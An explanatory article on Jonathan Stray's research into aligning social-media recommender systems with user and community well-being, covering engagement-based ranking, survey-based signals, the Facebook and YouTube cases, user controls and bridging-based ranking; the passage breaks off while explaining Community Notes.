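# Jonathan Stray on aligning recommender systems with human values and well-being

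## What recommender systems optimize, and what it means to align them

Jonathan Stray is a senior scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. He has degrees in computer science and journalism. According to a biography from the Knight First Amendment Institute, he programmed graphics at Adobe, edited at the Associated Press and taught at Columbia University. He then became a research fellow at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit with members from industry, universities and civil society, and moved to Berkeley in June 2021 (CHAI, 2021).

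Much of Stray's research concerns recommender systems, the software that selects and orders items such as posts, videos or products for each user. Facebook's feed, YouTube's home page and Google News all depend on one. The earliest ones, in the 1990s, relied on ratings. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, an account of a workshop in September 2020, describes how the GroupLens system asked readers of the Usenet discussion boards to rate each post with a single keystroke. Most people would not rate every post they read or film they watched, so designers turned to what users did anyway, which was clicking, buying, commenting and lingering. The industry calls this recorded behaviour engagement. Stray starts by asking what a recommender should optimize for if engagement is not enough.

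### How a feed is built

Platforms keep their ranking systems private, but company blog posts, engineers' papers, news investigations and leaks reveal a good deal about them. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) draws on these sources to describe a sequence of steps that most large platforms share.

Automated filters first take out whatever the platform prohibits. A step called candidate generation then cuts the remaining pool, which can run to millions of items, to 500 or so that might plausibly interest this user. On a feed of followed accounts the candidates are mostly the new posts from those accounts; elsewhere a small, fast model makes a rough first choice. Next comes ranking proper. Models trained on past behaviour estimate, for each candidate, the probability that this user will like it, reply to it, share it and so on. A formula, which some platforms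 call the value model, multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w(like) × P(like) + w(reply) × P(reply) + …

The system sorts the candidates by score, then adjusts the list as a whole, for instance to keep one big news story from filling all the top places.

The ranking depends heavily on the weights. Suppose a user has three posts waiting: a friend's holiday photo, an angry post about politics and a long article about local schools. The table gives invented predictions for each, including the chance that the user would call the post worth their time if asked. The last three columns show the score under different weights.

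| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | P("worth my time") | Like 1, reply 1 | Like 1, reply 10 | Like 1, reply 10, survey 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.50 | **0.21** | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Angry post | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.11 | **0.65** | 0.85 |
| Schools article | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.24 | **1.04** |

With equal weights, the photo ranks first. If a reply counts ten times as much as a like, the angry post ranks first. Adding the survey prediction moves the schools article from last place to first. The predictions about the user are the same in all three rankings.

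A tenfold ratio is realistic. The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that the ranking code X (formerly Twitter) has published makes about sixty predictions per post, with a weight of 0.5 on a like and 5 on a reply. Part of that difference exists because replies are rare, so their probabilities are tiny and need a larger weight to have a noticeable effect on the ranking.

An objective function is the single number that designers build a system to make as large as possible, and in ranking that number is the score. When people say that a company "maximizes engagement", they may mean any of several other things. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which Stray co-authored, reports on a workshop with staff of seven large platforms. It distinguishes between the terms in the ranking formula, the numbers a team checks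 in a one- or two-week test before launching a change, the numbers that team is responsible for over six to twelve months, and the company's headline goals, such as daily users or revenue. The formula may include predicted clicks only because someone believes that clicks bring people back.

### What engagement leaves out

Ranking by engagement generally keeps users coming back. Cunningham and colleagues report that when Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed for three months in 2020, those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. Advertising is not the only reason to optimize for engagement. According to the Partnership on AI, engagement also dominates recommendations at the BBC, because a service with no engagement has no users.

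No large platform ranks on engagement alone. Writers in Lawfare with long experience of working in and studying these companies argue that a company must look after its platform's health if it wants the platform to last, and they dispute the common picture of firms chasing clicks at any cost. An experiment inside Facebook, which Cunningham and colleagues also describe, partly supports them. The company removed some quality terms, such as penalties for clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, those users were more active by most measures, viewing around 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than users whose ranking had kept those terms, so a month of data can mislead even a company that only wants more usage.

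It is harder to establish whether users get what they want, because people choose whom to follow. Someone with a feed full of angry posts may have followed angry people. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, addressed this problem by comparing two feeds for the same person. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users through an online crowd-working site. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each participant, and the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in shuffled order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

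The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (the usual spread of ratings in the chronological feed). They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, each by 0.24, and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents, by 0.17. Participants liked the ranked selection very slightly better overall, by 0.06, but preferred the chronological one for political tweets, by 0.18. Twitter's own tests had found that ranking kept people on the site longer, so for political tweets, the selection that keeps people on the site longer is not the one they say they prefer.

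These effects are modest, and Milli and colleagues acknowledge limits to the study. Participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. They reacted to individual tweets at a single point in time, so the results don't show whether anyone's attitudes changed for longer than the survey lasted.

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X about their basic values in autumn 2024, using a standard set of nineteen, ranging from tradition to caring for others. They then used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. People followed accounts whose posts broadly matched their own values (a mean rank correlation of 0.30). But the posts the algorithm promoted from those accounts ran mildly against their values (−0.15), more so for Democrats (−0.23) than for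 Republicans (−0.04). In a replication, the Republican figure was slightly positive.

Likes and reposts tracked people's values fairly well in this study. Replies did so much less, and among Democrats the relationship was slightly negative, presumably because people reply to argue. In code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply could weigh up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suspect a loop in which users argue with a post, the ranking learns from the argument, and users then see more such posts. Their engagement data come from only 149 participants, and they say the mechanism still needs a causal test. If they are right, the problem is more that rankings give the most weight to the wrong kinds of engagement than that they use engagement at all.

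### Recommender alignment and values engineering

Stray's framing comes from AI alignment, the research on how to make an AI system act on the values of the person or organization it acts for, known as the principal. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) applies this problem to recommender systems and defines alignment as making recommendations fit the goals of users, system designers and society as a whole.

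This definition involves three parties rather than the textbook problem's single principal, and it contains no rule for cases where they disagree. Stray and colleagues leave it to others to say which values should take priority, and look for mechanisms through which a wide range of people could steer what a system recommends.

They first describe what companies were already doing. In about a dozen cases they find the same three phases, which are clearest in the case of clickbait. In identification, designers notice that users keep opening items with misleading titles and leaving soon after, and they define this as "clickbait". In operationalization, they turn the concept into a procedure for picking out instances. Yahoo and Facebook at first used simple behavioural measures, such as how long a reader stayed on a page before returning to the feed. These hand-made rules missed too much, so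 Facebook and Flipboard paid people to label examples and trained classifiers on the labels. In adjustment, designers use the classifier to change what users see. They can add "less clickbait" to the recommender's training goals, favour product changes that lower the measured amount of clickbait, or push individual items down the list as the feed loads.

Stray and colleagues call this practice values engineering. It works well for clickbait, which hardly anyone defends, but other concepts are harder to handle this way. The company Jigsaw trained a classifier for "toxic" comments on human judgments. Twitter tested it and the *New York Times* used it, but such classifiers can misread remarks in ways that depend on race and gender. Checking for misinformation may require a reporter, and Facebook's detection ultimately relies on professional fact-checkers and on users who flag false stories.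 The method can also promote qualities such as fairness. Spotify worked with a definition under which a playlist is fair if it includes artists at different levels of popularity, which a computer can measure.

Their main criticism of values engineering is that it is reactive. Companies address one problem at a time, often after it has spread, and each takes months or years of user research, labelling and training. A fix can also create a new problem that is harder to measure. For example, a company that switches from optimizing clicks to optimizing time spent may get less clickbait but more addiction. To some extent all engineering is reactive, since engineers can't fix a problem before someone notices it. The stronger criticism is that designers notice the problems that affect them and their friends, and define those problems according to their own moral views.

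An example of this came from the workshop with platform staff. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose to ask users whether a post was "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues observe that a company can experiment with wording until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial intervention.

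### Four proposals, and a test of one

Stray and colleagues sketch four approaches that might work better, starting with useful measures of alignment. Governments already assess well-being by asking people how they feel and by tracking statistics such as the unemployment rate, and the engineering association IEEE has collected the measures most applicable to AI. Shared tests would at least let outsiders compare recommenders.

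Participatory design would involve the people affected before a system launches, as well as in running it. The paper's example is a volunteer service that delivers donated food. Drivers, donors, recipients and staff answered questions about trade-offs, such as efficiency against equity, and the researchers used the answers to model each person's preferences. The service then made decisions by combining the models' rankings with a Borda count, which gives each option points according to how high each model ranks it. The researchers reported a better distribution of food, and participants thought the procedure fairer. Doing this would be much harder on a platform with billions of users, many of whom hold views on what *other* people should see, and somebody would first have to decide who counts as a stakeholder.

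Interactive value learning would let users continually influence what a recommender optimizes. The recommenders with the most troubling side effects are often those where users do little except scroll. Stray and colleagues borrow one technique, inverse reward design, from alignment research. It treats the metric a designer wrote as evidence about the goal rather than a complete statement of it, and infers what the designer probably meant. The metric is taken to be reliable in the situations the designer had in mind and doubtful elsewhere. One worry about interactive value learning is that few people use even the simple controls they already have.

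The last proposal is to design around informed, deliberative judgment, meaning what people think once they have time and information. Many people say, for instance, that they watch more television than they later approve of. A platform could show users a summary of their past month's recommendations and usage, give them time to reflect, and ask how well both matched their goals.

This idea fairly clearly implies that recommendations people endorse will leave them better off even if they click less. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) tested something close to this in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. They asked 898 people how much they "actually" wanted to read each of a set of news articles, and how much they would "ideally" want to. They trained models on the answers, then recommended one of ten articles to each of 6,488 new participants.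 The recommendation was the predicted actual favourite, the predicted ideal favourite or a random pick. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the actual and ideal recommendations differed.

The actual favourites drew more clicks (52% against 40%), and readers enjoyed them more. Readers of the ideal favourites felt better off afterwards (3.91 against 3.20 on a seven-point scale) and thought their time better spent (4.26 against 3.87). They also said they would pay about a fifth more per month for the service. In one pairing, the actual model tended to recommend a story about a paternity scandal, and the ideal model an article of personal finance tips.

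The prediction held, but the evidence is rather thin. Each person read a single article, and had to read it whether or not they had chosen to. Their stated inclination to use the service again rose only from 3.30 to 3.48, which is weak evidence that anyone would stay with such a feed for months. Rating how much one would ideally like to read something also takes only a few seconds. The rating may reflect a real aspiration or a wish to look like a serious reader, but it involves much less reflection than looking back over a month of one's own feed, which the experiment did not test.

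Political content exposes a tension within the definition of recommender alignment, because users can deliberately want a feed that does a divided society no good, and asking them more carefully will not change that. Milli and colleagues re-sorted each participant's twenty or so tweets by whether the participant had asked for more like them, and kept the top ten. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A variant that broke ties against hostile tweets avoided this imbalance, and a platform with more than twenty tweets to choose from might find civil posts from the other side that people would welcome. Stray's later work on bridging-based ranking, which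 favours content likely to build trust between opposed groups, is one response to the tension.

### The 2022 synthesis

Stray, Halevy and colleagues took up the same programme at much greater length in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022). Its 21 authors include staff of Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC, as well as legal scholars and psychiatrists. They list 31 values, from usefulness and privacy to tradition and environmental sustainability. For each value they suggest a way to measure it and a design that might serve it, except for social progress, for which they knew of no design.

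They also defend talking about values when much of the public debate is about harms. A news recommender should not spread falsehoods, but that rule does not determine which of the day's many true stories it should show. An optimizer needs a target, so its designers have to define what counts as good even if they only want to avoid harm.

To show how a value gets into a product, Stray and his colleagues describe an imaginary news service whose designers want readers to encounter more political viewpoints. The team checks past research for signs that such exposure backfires. It has raters judge whether sets of articles contain constructive contributions from several perspectives, and trains a model on their judgments. Before changing the ranking, it considers alternatives, such as showing related articles from other viewpoints under each item. Changing the ranking is difficult because diversity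 is a property of a whole list, while most systems score items one at a time. The team then runs live tests and, if engagement drops, negotiates within the company over whether the gain is worth the loss. Afterwards it limits how much later changes by other teams may erode the improvement, and keeps surveying users to check that the model still measures what it should. These steps follow the three phases of the earlier paper, with the company's internal politics included. Even with a good classifier, the attempt to build in a value can fail at any of these steps, including the internal negotiation.

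Stray and colleagues single out predicting survey answers as an emerging method of alignment. A platform asks a small fraction of users about particular items, trains a model to predict how any user would answer, and puts the prediction into the ranking formula, as in the last column of the table above. Companies were already doing this in 2022, with almost no public research on it. Two years later, five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe were using such surveys. One platform put the typical correlation between predicted and real answers at only about 0.2. Even so, in a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political content partly by predicted answers to a "worth your time" question, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

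The synthesis closes with eight open problems. Four are technical: better measurements of values, controls that people want to use, feedback from asking users as well as watching them, and ways to optimize for outcomes months away. Most systems optimize only for the next response. Two other problems concern cooperation, between companies and outside researchers and between engineers and lawmakers. For example, a draft European law required platforms to disclose the "main parameters" of systems that have hundreds of interacting components.

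The remaining two problems are more fundamental. One is that there is no agreed process for deciding which values a platform should track or how to settle conflicts among them. Voting rules can combine people's preferences, but someone must first decide who votes and on what, and Stray and colleagues remark that "there is more to democracy than voting systems". The other problem is separating cause from effect. Depressed people may use social media more, or social media may make people depressed, and it is hard to tell which, even with large observational studies. Experiments on the platforms may be the only reliable way to find out, and outside researchers would need the companies' help to run them.

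## Community well-being as an objective

The 2022 synthesis left open which values a platform should track. Stray's *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* (2020) had suggested starting with the measures of well-being that psychologists and governments already use. It proposes that companies set these measures as targets for their product teams and build them into their algorithms. The proposal covers any large commercial system that optimizes something, including online shops and software that assigns work, but its two real cases are Facebook and YouTube.

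### Personal and community well-being

Researchers usually treat an individual's well-being as a matter of experience and ask about it directly. A standard survey question asks people to rate their current satisfaction with their life overall from 0 to 10. The answers are similarly reliable across cultures and correlate with how people make major decisions. According to Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*, a shorter version of Stray's argument, passing moods have little effect on the answers.

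A community can be a place, such as a town, or a social group, such as a trade union or the members of a chat room. Its well-being includes conditions that no survey of personal feelings would capture. Stray cites the Better Life Index of the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, as an example of a suitable set of measures. The index combines life satisfaction with measures such as long-term unemployment, air pollution, voter turnout and whether people feel safe walking alone at night.

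Community well-being differs from the sum of everyone's life satisfaction, partly because totals and averages hide who loses. Suppose a change to a feed raises life satisfaction by 0.1 points for 9,000 people in a town and lowers it by 0.5 for the other 1,000. The average rises by 0.04, so a company that tracks only the average will count the change as a success, even if all 1,000 belong to one minority. Measures of individual satisfaction can also miss tolerance and polarization, because these are relations between people. Serving each user separately can also harm people who don't use the product. For example, a navigation app can shorten drivers' trips by sending them down a quiet street, which increases traffic for the residents.

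Choosing a community therefore means choosing who counts, and Stray wants companies to state that choice before they change anything.

### Managers and code as one system

Stray treats an algorithm's objective function and a product team's numerical targets as parts of one optimizing system, because the targets determine which code gets written. Between 2012 and 2016, YouTube was trying to reach a billion hours of viewing a day. Cristos Goodrow, a vice president of engineering there, recalled that engineers looked for changes that might add as little as 0.2% to watch time and found about 150 of them in 2016 alone. If each had added only 0.2%, together they would have raised watch time by about 35%.

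Cunningham notes in *Ranking by Engagement* that individual teams often have targets for short-run engagement. If a company adds well-being to the ranking formula but keeps such a target, the team will probably continue to launch changes that work against well-being. A team whose target is well-being can also do more than adjust the formula's weights. For example, it could replace the ranked feed with a chronological list or add features that limit screen time.

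Stray acknowledges that describing a platform as a single optimizer is a simplification. A large platform may have hundreds of optimizing components, though a few high-level goals usually determine its main outputs.

### Facebook and "meaningful social interactions"

Stray reconstructed both cases from company posts, published interviews, an earnings call and engineers' papers, so they rely mostly on the companies' own accounts. At the time, he worked for the Partnership on AI, which receives donations from Facebook and Google, though neither company funded the paper.

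In December 2017, two Facebook researchers wrote on the company's blog that the effects of social media depend on how people use it. They said that exchanging messages and comments with people one cares about can be good for well-being, while passive scrolling may make people feel worse. Published research at the time supported this distinction. A month later, Mark Zuckerberg announced that product teams would stop focusing on "relevant content" and aim for "meaningful social interactions".

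Facebook asked a panel of thousands of people which interactions and content they had found meaningful, on or off the platform. It then built a model to predict whether showing a post to a given user would lead to a meaningful interaction, using data such as the user's past behaviour and the post's content. Facebook added the prediction to its ranking formula and made the metric a goal for the product team. It therefore used a proxy for well-being at both levels of Stray's optimizing system, the algorithm and the team that managed it.

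Facebook told investors that updates to its video recommendations, along with other quality changes, had reduced time spent on the site by roughly 5% in the last quarter of 2017, or 50 million hours a day. These updates came before the News Feed change, which had the same aim and which people often mistakenly credit with the drop. The figure is decent evidence that the company would accept less usage, at least for a while, but it doesn't measure whether users felt better.

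### YouTube's satisfaction surveys

YouTube had moved from counting views to counting watch time because, Goodrow reasoned, people are happier watching seven minutes of a ten-minute video than all of a one-minute video. Google later conceded that longer viewing does not always mean a positive experience. In 2015, YouTube began asking people in surveys whether they were satisfied with particular recommendations, and its engineers added satisfaction to the ranking objectives alongside clicks and viewing.

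YouTube also stopped recommending "trashy, tabloid-style" videos. Goodrow's example is one called "World's Worst Parents", with a picture of a baby in a pot on a stove. After three weeks, the policy had reduced watch time by half a percent. By three months, watch time had risen above its old level, which Goodrow attributed to people seeking out more satisfying videos.

YouTube never called any of this a well-being programme. Stray assumes that satisfaction is close enough to well-being to count, which is generous because someone drifting into an extremist movement could be satisfied with every video recommended along the way.

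Stray's main criticism is that neither company reported consulting the people it meant to benefit or published any results for well-being. Facebook's panel supplied data for the prediction model, but there is no record that the company asked users whether "meaningful social interactions" was the right goal. Both companies also measured outcomes for individuals, so even good results would not have shown the effect on any community.

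### What the leaked documents showed

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked a large collection of Facebook's internal documents, which showed that the company had tested its metric against well-being. Cunningham and colleagues describe a 2018 survey of 100,000 people that compared users of the new ranking with a holdout group, who had gone without the change for six months. The survey found no difference in general well-being. In another 2018 test, the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction with the product rose by 0.5%.

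A survey of that size should have been able to detect quite a small effect. By a common rule of thumb, an experiment needs about 16/d² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations. If Facebook had divided its respondents evenly, it would have had that chance of detecting a difference of just under 0.02 standard deviations. Holdout groups usually contain less than half the sample, so the real survey was probably somewhat less sensitive.

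However, if publishers respond to a ranking change by writing angrier posts, a holdout test will not reveal the harm, because people in both groups see those posts. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2021, from the same leak, that Facebook's researchers had found publishers and political parties turning to outrage because it did well under the new ranking. Cunningham and colleagues likewise warn that experiments on individual users miss how publishers respond to ranking. In 2021 Facebook removed all the weight it had placed on predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts.

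This evidence counts heavily against the proxy. Research had linked active use to well-being, but that did not guarantee that a ranking designed to produce more interaction would improve anyone's life, since arguing with a stranger is also active use. The evidence counts less clearly against Stray's method, in which companies should check a metric against real outcomes and replace it if it fails. Facebook ran the check but did not publish the result. Still, a defender of the method could excuse almost any failure by blaming the proxy.

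Changes in ranking barely affect broad measures of well-being, which is a harder problem for the method. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that typical effects on well-being, polarization and similar outcomes are below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. By the rule above, detecting an effect of 0.05 takes about 6,400 people per group, and an effect of 0.01 takes 160,000. A team can't easily use a measure to guide its decisions if every change it wants to try needs a survey that large. A small average effect can also hide large effects on a few people. Diet videos, for example, may be harmless to most viewers but dangerous to someone with an eating disorder.

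One platform at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe had concluded that "a narrow scope works", meaning that it is feasible to reduce unwanted contact from strangers for teenagers but hard to raise general well-being. Similarly, in an Instagram study, hiding like counts reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but had no effect on general well-being. These findings suggest a more modest version of the 2020 proposal, in which teams try to improve specific experiences and use life satisfaction as an occasional check.

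### A process in four steps

From the two cases and from research on participatory design, Stray derives a process that he thinks could work for many kinds of system:

1. Identify the community that the system affects, and involve its members.
2. Choose a well-being metric, from an existing framework if possible.
3. Use it as a target for the team, as part of the algorithm's objective, or both.
4. Evaluate what happened to people, and adapt the metric or the system.

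He also wants companies to be transparent throughout, because outsiders cannot take part or hold a company to account without knowing what it is doing.

Involving a community is easier when it is small and has clear boundaries. *A framework for designing AI systems that support community wellbeing* (van der Maden, Lomas and Hekkert, 2023) describes My Wellness Check, a system built with students, staff and mental health professionals at a university during the COVID-19 pandemic. The system surveyed students and staff about their well-being over two years, partly on factors they had named themselves, and administrators used the answers to decide what to do. In an experiment with 1,719 people, the assessment designed with the community had more predictive value than other well-being assessments, and people preferred it. The experiment tested only the questionnaire, and van der Maden and colleagues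 say it does not prove that the whole system works.

Choosing a valid metric is difficult because nobody can observe community well-being directly. A fall in measured polarization may only mean that a minority has stopped speaking up. A news service that wants its readers to become more tolerant could score each list of articles by the average political distance between every pair of them, but that score describes only the articles. Exposure to opposing views can increase polarization, so the service would have to measure the readers' tolerance itself.

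Another difficulty is that the outcomes that matter may take months to appear. YouTube's tabloid policy would have failed even a three-week test if watch time were the only measure.

A well-being metric is also subject to Goodhart's law, which says that once a measure becomes a target, people change their behaviour and it no longer measures what it did. This happened with Facebook's engagement ranking. In 2019 the company found that people outside the United States, mostly in Kosovo and Macedonia, were running a substantial share of the most popular American pages and groups for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans. They mainly copied posts that had already drawn high engagement. A survey-based metric would give such operators a different set of successful posts to copy.

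A target can also go wrong without anyone gaming it. Predicted survey answers may correlate with real ones at only about 0.2. If the relationship is linear, posts with predictions three standard deviations above the mean will get real answers that average only 0.6 standard deviations above it. The ranking picks posts with extreme predictions, and most of their apparent advantage is prediction error.

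To counter the gaming of metrics, Stray proposes continually monitoring and changing them. He would want this even if nobody cheated, because conditions also change. Many machine learning models, for example, stopped working when the pandemic began. But a company that is free to replace its metrics can also drop one that makes it look bad. This risk, which Stray does not discuss at length, is a good reason for his insistence on transparency.

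The 2022 synthesis also did not resolve the last difficulty, disagreement over what counts as a good outcome. Stray thinks only public deliberation can settle it. His four steps leave room for that deliberation but include no way to end it if people continue to disagree.

### Why user control is not enough

A company could avoid choosing a metric by letting each user decide what to see. Stray calls user control essential, "perhaps even necessary", but argues that it cannot be sufficient. His argument has four premises:

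1. People can manage only a small number of controls, and a few controls cannot express a detailed idea of well-being.
2. Most people will leave most settings alone, so the defaults have to promote well-being, and somebody has to choose them.
3. People do not have equal access to the choices on offer, because some lack the information to choose well or cannot afford the best option.
4. Even if all users got exactly what they asked for, the combined result could be bad for the community, since shared goods depend on social norms and collective action as well as individual choices.

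Stray concludes that algorithms need collective governance for much the same reasons that societies do, and that well-being metrics can inform that governance as they inform public policy. His point about collective results is enough to show that user controls would be insufficient even if everyone used them perfectly. But it does not establish that metrics should fill the gap, since laws or professional editors might fill part of it.

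Stray's paper mentioned natural-language interfaces as a way around the limit on the number of controls, and Meta has since built one. On October 13, 2026, it announced that Facebook users could describe what they wanted to see in their own words. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*, reports that users can also add or remove topics on a list of interests that Facebook infers from their activity. A large language model interprets the written requests, and recommendations can change within the same session.

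Because of this, the first premise as Stray stated it largely no longer holds. A user can now type "keep my local newspaper, but fewer disaster videos", an example from Trattner's *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (2026) that would be awkward to set in a menu. But the system may not follow the request. Meta combines it with existing signals, and Hutchinson reports that a newly added interest gets extra weight only for a limited period. Trattner, who studies news recommenders, asks what happens when later behaviour conflicts with an instruction, as when someone asks for fewer disaster videos and then watches one. Trattner thinks an explicit removal should stay in force for its stated duration unless the user deliberately changes it.

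Strong evidence supports the premise about defaults. Staff from most platforms at the workshop said that only a few percent of users use any control other than following accounts. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the option on, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default. Staff at the workshop, held before Meta built its tool, thought a conversational assistant might raise these numbers but doubted that people who ignore buttons would write full sentences. Prompts and more visible controls can help, and one platform had increased participation as much as tenfold. Trattner also argues that better controls cannot replace safe defaults for people who never open the settings.

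Stray overlooks that controls few people use can still improve everyone's default feed. In 2022 Facebook trained a model on negative feedback that users rarely give, such as taps on the X in the corner of a post, and used its predictions in ranking. Cunningham and colleagues report that "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3% and that viral inflammatory content became 8–10% less prevalent.

Meta's tool does not address community well-being, because each request changes only the feed of the person who makes it. A user who wants more attacks on the other political party can presumably ask for them.

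### What it costs a company

Stray points out that testing a ranking formula against past sales holds everyone's behaviour fixed. If the formula already maximizes profit, such a test will show no gain in profit from adding well-being or any other objective. He imagines an online shop that ranks products partly by their carbon footprint. Some customers might buy more from such a shop, and manufacturers would have a reason to offer greener products, but neither response would appear in the old sales data.

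The industry evidence that Cunningham and colleagues collected partly supports him. Workshop participants generally believed that many measures of quality, such as penalties for clickbait, improve long-term retention, meaning that more users keep coming back. Facebook's two-year experiment also suggests this. When YouTube switched in 2012 from maximizing clicks to a mix of clicks and watch time, clicks fell at first and retention later rose. Several platforms also said that predicted answers to at least one of their survey questions correlated with retention, but Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence for this. Adoption also seems uneven, since most platforms at the workshop used such surveys, but the Knight-Georgetown Institute describes using surveys as signals for recommendation as "far from pervasive".

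Companies may not know the cost themselves. To find the weights that maximize retention, a platform would have to run many large, long experiments, and it could still test only a small share of the possible combinations. Observational data are more plentiful, but they mix the effect of the ranking with differences between users. Cunningham and colleagues found no consensus on how to make the estimate.

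Most of this evidence concerns clickbait, spam and similar nuisances, which annoy the users the company wants to keep. Harm to non-users or to relations between groups gives users no obvious reason to leave the platform. Stray does not expect business and social goals to generally coincide, and he accepts that some harms may require a company to give up a feature, a product or its business model.

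## Bridging-based ranking and the aim of better conflict

Political division is one of the community outcomes that surveys of individual satisfaction miss. In *Designing Recommender Systems to Depolarize*, Stray (2021) asked how changes to recommender systems might make political conflict less destructive.

His main concern is affective polarization, dislike and distrust of the opposing political side relative to one's own. It differs from disagreement over policy, since people can argue about taxes and remain friends, or despise each other's party despite holding nearly the same views. Researchers often measure it with a feeling thermometer, a survey question on which people rate how warmly they feel toward a group from 0 to 100. A voter who gives their own party 80 and the other party 25 has a gap of 55.

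Stray takes his aim, conflict transformation, from professional peacebuilders. It tries to make a conflict constructive, whereas conflict resolution tries to end it. In *Can social media help depolarize divided nations?*, Hendrix (2021) interviewed Stray about the paper, and Stray gave democracy as an example because people still fight over who governs, but by voting instead of using sticks.

*The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media* (Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri, 2023) describes the difference in more detail. A destructive conflict spreads beyond whatever started it, each side demands uniformity from its members, and militants take over from conciliatory people. In a constructive conflict, opponents may want incompatible things but still accept each other's right to fight for them. Some conflict is necessary to hold power to account and achieve justice, so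 Stray and his co-authors don't want platforms to suppress it or to decide which movement is in the right.

### Social media as a place to intervene

Stray doubts that social media is the main driver of a country's polarization. In the interview with Hendrix, he pointed out that American polarization has risen fastest among older people, who use the internet less, and that many countries with heavy social media use have not become more polarized. Two experiments in which people stopped using Facebook gave opposite results. Americans who left for a month around the 2018 midterm elections moved slightly closer together on the issues. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, people who stayed off Facebook during a week of genocide remembrance were more polarized than those who kept using it, because their offline circles were very uniform.

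These experiments have the same weakness as Facebook's holdout test because, as Stray and colleagues note, people who leave the platform still live among others who respond to its incentives. More recent evidence also suggests that ranking plays a larger role than the 2021 paper could show. According to Tech Policy Press' *Algorithms Shift Polarization Why Does Policy Still Miss the Real Problem*, researchers writing in *Science* re-ranked people's X feeds with a browser extension and shifted their political attitudes by as much as several years of change in long-term American surveys. This supports Stray's more practical claim that recommender systems are a useful place to intervene even if they are not the main cause of polarization, though it does not establish what drives polarization nationally.

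He identifies three points where a platform could do so. Moderation determines what is on the platform, ranking determines who sees what, and presentation covers the buttons and controls. Presentation can have a surprisingly large effect. On a Reddit science forum, a three-line notice about appropriate comments nearly halved the number that moderators had to delete.

Moderation has more serious limits. People can escalate a conflict without breaking any rule, for instance by posting a stream of accurate but frightening crime reports. Stray and colleagues add that classifiers make more errors in some languages than in others, so moderating a conflict between language groups will always favour one of them.

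Stray's first suggestion for ranking was to show people civil arguments from the other side, but he told Hendrix he doubted that this or almost any other specific proposal would work, since nobody was known to have tried one at scale. He therefore wants platforms to start by measuring polarization continuously, for example with feeling thermometers, and to use the results when evaluating new features. Later, they might train models to predict how particular content changes people's feelings about the other side and include those predictions in the objective function.

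Stray called this last step "kind of a scary thought" but still thinks it may be necessary, because stoking division is an effective way to engage people and an optimizer can learn to do it without anyone intending it. The 2022 version of the paper acknowledges the usual risks of making any metric a target. Polarization measures can also disagree with one another. Aviv Ovadya and Luke Thorburn, who research the same problem, cite an experiment in which one intervention reduced hostility toward the other party but increased support for violence against it.

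### What bridging-based ranking rewards

In *Bridging-Based Ranking*, Ovadya (2022) proposes a more direct approach, a system that rewards content for helping to bridge divides. Given two articles about immigration, it would favour the one more likely to help opposing sides understand each other. Ovadya cares less about any single reader than about what people choose to write. Attention brings money and power, so a feed that rewards bridging might change how politicians and journalists behave.

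Ovadya and Thorburn, who has also written with Stray, then developed the proposal into a broader research programme. In *Bridging Systems*, Thorburn (2024) summarizes its aim as building mutual understanding and trust across divides. A ranking system can't observe trust directly, so it needs a proxy signal, most commonly one of two kinds.

Diverse approval favours items that win approval from people who usually disagree. Suppose members of two parties rate posts from 0 to 5. Post A scores 5 with one party and 2 with the other, while post B scores 3 with both.

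| Ranking rule | Post A | Post B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, parties of equal size | 3.5 | 3 | A |
| Average, party that likes A has 90% of users | 4.7 | 3 | A |
| Average, party that likes A has 10% of users | 2.3 | 3 | B |
| Lower of the two party scores | 2 | 3 | B |

The average depends on which party has more users, so a large party can push a post to the top on its own. Ranking by the lower score prevents this, but the rule is harsh because it would also rank a post that scores 2.1 with both parties above A, giving up 2.9 points of one party's approval to gain 0.1 of the other's.

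Community Notes, the feature that lets users of X attach corrections to misleading posts, uses a more flexible method. In simplified form, it models each rating as

rating = rater's generosity + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

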